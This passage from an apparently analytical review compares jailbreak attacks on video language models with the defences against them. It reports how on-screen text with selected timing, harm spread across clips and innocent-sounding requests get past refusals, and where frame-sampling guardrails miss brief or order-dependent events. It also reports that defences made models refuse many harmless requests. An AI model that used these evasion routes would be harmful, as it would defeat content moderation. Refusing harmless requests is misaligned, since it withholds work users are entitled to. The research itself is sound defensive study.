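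Scores are therefore more reliable within one format than between formats. For responses to videos, the refusal directions in *V-DEAL* separated refusals from other answers fairly well, with values between 0.85 and 0.96 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The score thus predicts refusals among videos, but this doesn't show that a lower score explains why videos get fewer refusals than text.

Researchers have to change a direction to show that it affects behaviour. D'Incà and colleagues derived refusal directions from text alone and strengthened them while the models processed Video-SafetyBench.

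| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| Molmo2-8B | 28.8% | 69.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.7% | 11.9% |

The result shows that a direction learned from text can make at least three of the four models refuse video requests. It does not show that a weak signal in this direction caused the original failures, because a change can restore refusals without reversing whatever weakened them. The test also used only harmful requests, so it does not show how many harmless video requests the models would have refused after the change.

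Xiao and colleagues obtained a similar result with images. They took the difference between a model's hidden states for harmful text it refused and for harmful image requests it answered, then added that difference to the hidden states for the image requests. This made the model more likely to refuse, and in some layers it affected harmful requests much more than harmless ones. Refusals of image and video requests may therefore depend on much the same mechanism, in which case there is less reason to assume a separate weakness for video.

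Other interventions have failed. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) summarises several studies in which a model's internal representations did not match its behaviour. In some of them, researchers used a probe to find a direction, but changing it had no effect on what the model did. A pattern in hidden states that accompanies weaker refusals is therefore worth testing with an intervention, but the pattern alone does not show that it causes them.

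None of these studies remeasured the hidden states after reordering the frames. If a harmful video scored the same whether its frames were in order, shuffled or frozen, the sequence of events could not explain its lower score.

### Newer proprietary models

Kang and colleagues also tested two proprietary models with one to five clips, and additional clips had little effect on one of them.

| Model and type of request | One clip | Five clips |
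|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, typed | 34.4% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on-screen | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, typed | 23.2% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, on-screen | 26.2% | 23.3% |

Adding clips made Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly less safe only when the request was on screen. For GPT-5-mini, the changes were small and went in both directions.

The most recent comparison, from August 2026, is by Zhou and colleagues. The table averages results across their two collections of 50 requests and counts an attack as successful if any of five tries worked.

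| Type of video | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Static written request | 5% | 59% |
| Several different clips | 13% | 74% |
| On-screen text with equal timing | 11% | 81% |
| On-screen text with selected timing | 71% | 92% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash gave harmful answers far more often than GPT-5 to the first three types of video. Several different clips drew harmful answers more often than the static request did on both models, but these videos also differ in content and in how they present the request. On GPT-5, the eight-point difference is eight requests out of 100.

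The gap between the two models is much larger than most of the effects of video. The same is true in Video-SafetyBench, where the attack success rate on innocent-sounding requests was 19.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 78.3% for Qwen-VL-Max. A developer's general approach to safety may therefore matter more than whether the harmful content is a video or a still image.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have successors, but no one seems to have published results on these tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The question also differs by company. Applications that use current OpenAI or Anthropic models have to supply video as still images, the format in which Kang and colleagues found fewer harmful answers. Gemini models accept both video files and images, so researchers could give them the same frames in both formats, with the same number of tokens, and then shuffle the frames.

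## What defences repair and what they leave open

Kang and colleagues based a defence on their finding that still images draw fewer harmful answers than videos do. Before a model processes a video, their filter picks one frame at random and prompts the same model to judge whether the picture is safe. If the reply contains an apology, the system blocks the video.

They compared the filter with two defences that only add text to the request. One is a general safety prompt, and the other, AdaShield, also tells the model to check for unsafe content before it answers. The table shows attack success rates for videos with four clips and the request written on screen.

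| Model | No defence | Safety prompt | AdaShield | One-frame filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.3% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% | 57.1% | 15.7% | 0.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.3% | 33.0% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 50.7% | 50.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Average | 67.3% | 52.8% | 29.5% | 17.4% |

The filter adds only one question about a single frame. But this test suits it unusually well, because the harmful request stays at the bottom of every frame, so the filter will see it whichever frame it picks.

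A brief event is much harder to catch this way. If an event lasts d seconds in a video of T seconds, the chance that at least one of k random frames shows it is

1 − (1 − d/T)ᵏ

If a two-minute video contains a four-second event, a single random frame has a 3.3% chance of capturing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 89 random frames, whereas about 30 evenly spaced frames guarantee capture. However, with random sampling, an uploader cannot know in advance which moments will be sampled.

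Cao and colleagues had already suggested reducing omissions by checking random frames with an image model. They expected such a model to detect small details better because it usually doesn't compress its tokens, but they worried about how much computing it would take and did not test the idea.

Checking more frames does not help when no single frame is harmful. A filter that checks the man in the bar and the man in the car separately has no basis for flagging either. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, an image filter missed some harmful clips even when it checked every frame.

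It is also unclear why the filter beat AdaShield by 40 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, since the two use similar instructions. Kang and colleagues credit models' stronger safety training for images. But the filter also seems to ask its question separately, without the cover story that accompanies the video. Asking that question separately about the whole video would show which difference matters.

Kang and colleagues do not seem to have measured how often the filter blocks harmless videos. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 0%, so the 0.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B is hard to interpret, especially since that model often refused harmless questions paired with a blank image. The researchers say that the filter works around the weakness in video without fixing it.

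### Prompts that make a model describe the evidence

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang and colleagues found that models often recognise harm in a video without refusing the request. Their defence is a prompt that tells the model to summarise what the video shows, then consider that summary alongside the request before deciding whether to answer. A second version adds eight worked examples.

On 2,510 harmful videos with innocent-sounding requests, the prompt alone cut harmful answers from 48.3% to 0.8%, averaged over six models. Adding the examples cut them to 0.09%. On a separate benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers 0.14% of the time with the prompt, compared with 0.34% and 3.56% with two versions of an earlier defence that retrains the model.

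The prompt changes neither the models nor the frames they receive, so the models already had the information they needed to avoid these answers. This supports the view that they failed to use information in the frames. Because the prompt adds no new frames, it cannot help with anything that happens between the original eight.

This defence could make models refuse many harmless requests in ordinary use. With the eight examples, five of the six models refused more than 98% of the requests, and InternVideo2.5-8B refused all 2,510. Every video in the test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The sixth model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refused only 26% of the requests with the examples and gave harmless answers to nearly all the rest, so at least one model did not need to refuse everything to avoid giving harmful answers.

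*Risk Awareness Injection* reports that AdaShield lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's scores by about 3% on a general test of perception and reasoning. The paper's own method, which adds learned signals of risk to the visual tokens, reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0.00% on the openly harmful requests in Video-SafetyBench, compared with 1.53% for the closest competing method. This leaves little room for improvement on that benchmark, but the benchmark does not test whether a model follows a sequence of events.

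Prompts can do something about sequences, as the step-by-step instructions in *Distributed Implicit Harm* did.

### Safety training made for video

Training can make a model more cautious without a special prompt. In *From Evaluation to Defense*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 77,646 video-question pairs covering 19 kinds of harm and ten language communities. They removed videos in which little changed, such as interviews, and used 46,000 examples to train VideoSafety-R1, a safer version of the small open model VideoLLaMA3-2B.

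The first stage used 6,000 examples. The researchers added an "alarm token", a trainable vector, to the end of the video tokens and another to the end of the text tokens. The model learned to use each one to classify its part of the input as harmful or safe while also learning to give a suitable answer. The training minimised

answer error + λ₁ · video classification error + λ₂ · text classification error

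where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each classification.

Another 15,000 examples trained the model to reason about the video and the request before answering. The last 25,000 were for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and learns from those with the highest rewards. An answer earned a higher reward for using the correct format, classifying the video and the text correctly, and resembling a safe reference answer. Resemblance counted for more when either classification was wrong, so the model had more freedom in its wording once it had recognised what was harmful.

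The table shows the results, together with those of the original model when it received no video. A safe response is a refusal or a harmless answer.

| | Original, with video | Original, without video | VideoSafety-R1, with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests with harmful videos | 18.4% | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests with harmless videos | 21.5% | 88.4% | 97.6% |
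| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% |

The paper gives the gain in the first row as 65.1 points, but its own figures differ by 71.1.

Attaching any video weakened the original model's refusals, and the model was almost as unsafe with a harmless video as with a harmful one. Its main problem was therefore not a failure to follow harmful events, since the harmless videos contained none. After training, it responded to harmful requests about as safely as it had without video, and it also refused about as many harmless requests. VideoSafety-R1 seems mainly to restore caution that the model already had for text.

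Its results on still images support the same conclusion. The share of safe responses to one set of harmful requests with images rose from 30.1% to 89.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning alone accounted for 55.6 of the 71.1 points gained on harmful videos, but it raised the share on those images only to 37.0%. Most of the improvement on images came with reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues do not seem to have tested shuffled or frozen videos, so there is no evidence that the model learned to use the order of frames.

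Training against jailbreaks barely affected the model's ordinary video skills, lowering accuracy on four video-understanding benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The bigger problem is that the model refused more than one in eight harmless requests, up from about one in 140. Some of these requests came with a harmful video, such as when a moderator asks what a violent clip shows. A refusal might alert the moderator, but it does not describe the violence. This training can therefore leave the model still omitting things from its summaries, or make it refuse to summarise a video it would previously have summarised misleadingly.

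*SafeVid* also trains models on video safety examples, but generates them from detailed written descriptions of the videos. The model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. A description can record that a man drank before he drove, so this method could teach a model to judge a sequence of events. It would not teach the model to perceive the order of events if its encoder or frame sampling had already lost that information.

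The specially trained models in *Distributed Implicit Harm* and Han and colleagues' training on reversed clips provide better evidence that training can improve temporal reasoning itself.

### Separate guardrail models

A platform can also screen videos with a second model, called a guardrail, without changing its main one. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) presents an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained to check videos against written policies and explain its verdicts. The model covers six kinds of harm, including violence, abuse and misinformation.

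SafeWatch uses a small network to divide the video into events, then gives the guardrail one frame from each event instead of frames sampled at a fixed stride. This should work well for a violent clip inserted into a cooking video, because the picture changes abruptly at both ends. It may work less well for a theft within a continuous shot of a train carriage, because the network has to detect a new event without a cut. Even if it does, one frame cannot show whether a hand is taking a wallet or putting it back.

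The guardrail then scores each visual token by its relevance to each policy and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Chen and colleagues report that removing 90% of the tokens lowered accuracy by less than one point. That is reassuring for harm that looks like a policy violation, but a glass of beer doesn't, so the guardrail might discard the tokens that show it even if the man later gets into his car.

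On real videos, SafeWatch averaged 72.6% accuracy and took 3.9 seconds per video, compared with 43.4% and 6.3 seconds for GPT-4o. It also did better than GPT-4o on three kinds of content that its training had not covered, including road accidents (78.5% against 67.3%).

*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller successor with two stages. First, a probe reads the internal output of a 2-billion-parameter model and classifies the video as safe or as one of six kinds of harm. If the probe is at least 90% confident, its classification is final. Otherwise, the model receives the probe's scores and a caption for each frame, and reasons about the video before deciding.

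The researchers found wrong labels in the SafeWatch data and kept only training examples that seemed to improve the model's verdicts on a separate set of videos. That left 48,000 of the original two million examples (2.4%). The table shows their results on 535 AI-generated clips.

| Guardrail or model | Average accuracy over seven categories | Accuracy on safe videos |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 76.7% | 79.5% |
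| SafeLens, first stage only | 73.1% | 87.6% |
| SafeWatch | 59.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9% | 88.5% |

SafeWatch scored 72.0% on AI-generated videos in its own paper. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Nahin and colleagues treated safe videos as a separate category, whereas the original scores for each kind of harm also included harmless videos, which are easier to classify correctly.

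SafeLens has the best average, but the average gives safe videos only one seventh of the weight. SafeLens wrongly flagged 20.5% of safe videos and SafeWatch 9.2%. At those rates, on a platform where 99% of uploads are harmless, SafeLens would classify about 80% of all uploads correctly and SafeWatch about 90%. Part of this gap comes from SafeLens's slower reasoning, which raised its average by 3.6 points over the first stage alone but also raised the share of safe videos flagged from 12.4% to 20.5%.

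Some of SafeLens's lead over general-purpose models comes from familiarity with the dataset. The small model inside it averaged 38.4% before training on this data and 65.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, which put it ahead of GPT-5.4. But its accuracy on safe videos fell from 95.6% to 45.0%. With fine-tuning alone, it would have misclassified more than half of the safe videos, too many for a useful filter.

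Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of reasoning to sound in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. They trained guardrails with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio, and report better results than earlier guardrails. A guardrail that also processes the soundtrack could in principle catch an insult that a frames-only guardrail would miss because the insult comes from combining harmless pictures with a harmless voice-over.

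None of these results measures how well a guardrail handles time. The clips in the SafeLens test average six seconds, and SafeLens samples at most one frame per second, so it usually receives about six frames. A four-second event would fill most of a clip that short. Researchers could test for missed moments by inserting the same event into videos of increasing length, and they could test whether a guardrail tracks order by using reversed clips.

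### What denser sampling and two stages cost

The obvious remedy for missed moments is to sample more frames. Chen and colleagues give 256 tokens per frame for InternVL2, the model on which they built SafeWatch. At that rate, ten minutes of video costs

600 seconds · 1 frame per second · 256 tokens = 153,600 tokens

At four frames per second, the total is 614,400 tokens. A million-token input limit would hold about 16 minutes of video, compared with 65 minutes at one frame per second. Four times as many tokens also require 16 times as many comparisons between them.

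In return, a half-second punch always appears in at least one frame.

A two-stage design can avoid most of this processing by sampling densely only where something looks suspicious. HD-Guard, the two-model system for household robots, does this when its small model gives a yellow label. The table compares four ways to process ten minutes of video. The two-stage rows assume that the first stage marks 30 seconds for closer inspection. The last row uses 16 tokens per frame for the first stage, the setting Cao and colleagues list for the model Apollo.

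| Sampling | Tokens | Chance that no frame shows a half-second event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame per second | 153,600 | 50% |
| 4 frames per second | 614,400 | 0% |
| 1 frame per second, then 4 for the marked 30 seconds | 176,640 | About 50% |
| 4 frames per second at 16 tokens each, then 256 tokens each for the marked 30 seconds | 69,120 | 0% |

The method in the third row uses 71% fewer tokens than uniform dense sampling, but it hardly improves the chance of catching a brief event. If the first stage misses the punch, it has no basis for marking that moment. The method in the last row uses less than half the tokens of one detailed frame per second and always includes the punch, but 16 tokens may not give enough image detail to show that a raised arm is a punch.

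SafeLens saves time in a different way, by settling easy videos early. If the first stage takes t₁ seconds and settles a share c of the videos, and the second takes t₂ seconds, the average time is

t₁ + (1 − c) · t₂

The probe takes 0.04 seconds and the second stage takes 5.02. On the validation videos, the probe settled 67.4% of cases without the second stage, which gives an average of 1.68 seconds. The measured average on the test clips was 1.76 seconds, about a third of what it would be if every clip went through the second stage.

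The probe was right in 94.9% of the cases it settled, so about 3.4% of all videos received a wrong verdict that the second stage never reviewed. The true share may be higher, because the researchers also used these videos to choose the training data and the confidence threshold. Harm that depends on the sequence of scenes could easily end up in this group, since a series of ordinary scenes may look like an easy case. If the frames miss a moment, the second stage cannot recover it, because it works from the same frames as the probe.

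These savings are not quite enough for live warnings. The median danger in *PaSBench-Video* was visible for 3.0 seconds before the accident. A warning would need 3.26 seconds: half a second to wait for a frame, 1.76 seconds to compute and one second for a person to react. The probe alone would easily be fast enough, but it was trained to classify harmful content in complete clips, and nobody seems to have tested whether it can predict an accident.

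Denser sampling may also weaken other defences. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL responded less safely to harmful requests as the frame rate rose, although Kang and colleagues found almost no change between four and eight frames per second. A developer who raises the frame rate to reduce omissions should therefore retest refusals.

### Which failures each defence addresses

Extra frames help with missed moments but did little in the tests of playback direction, distributed harm and accident warnings.

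In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured how the defence, or a close variant, affects that failure. "Argued" means the entry follows from how the defence works, without a direct test. "Unknown" means there is neither a test nor a strong argument.

| Defence | Missed moment | Misread order | Sequence-dependent harm | Late warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking frames as still images | Argued: needs many frames | Argued: no help | Tested: misses some | Unknown |
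| Safety prompts | Argued: no help | Unknown | Tested: some help | Argued: longer delay |
| VideoSafety-R1 | Argued: no help | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training on distributed harm | Argued: no help | Unknown | Tested: large gain | Unknown |
| Training on reversed clips | Argued: no help | Tested: helps with direction, hardly with the order of actions | Unknown | Unknown |
| SafeWatch | Argued: helps if it detects the event | Argued: loses order within an event | Unknown | Argued: too slow |
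| SafeLens | Argued: no help with events under a second | Unknown | Unknown | Argued: slightly too slow |
| More frames, or frames chosen by the question | Tested: helps | Tested: little help | Tested: no help beyond about eight frames | Tested: no help |
| HD-Guard | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: small gain |
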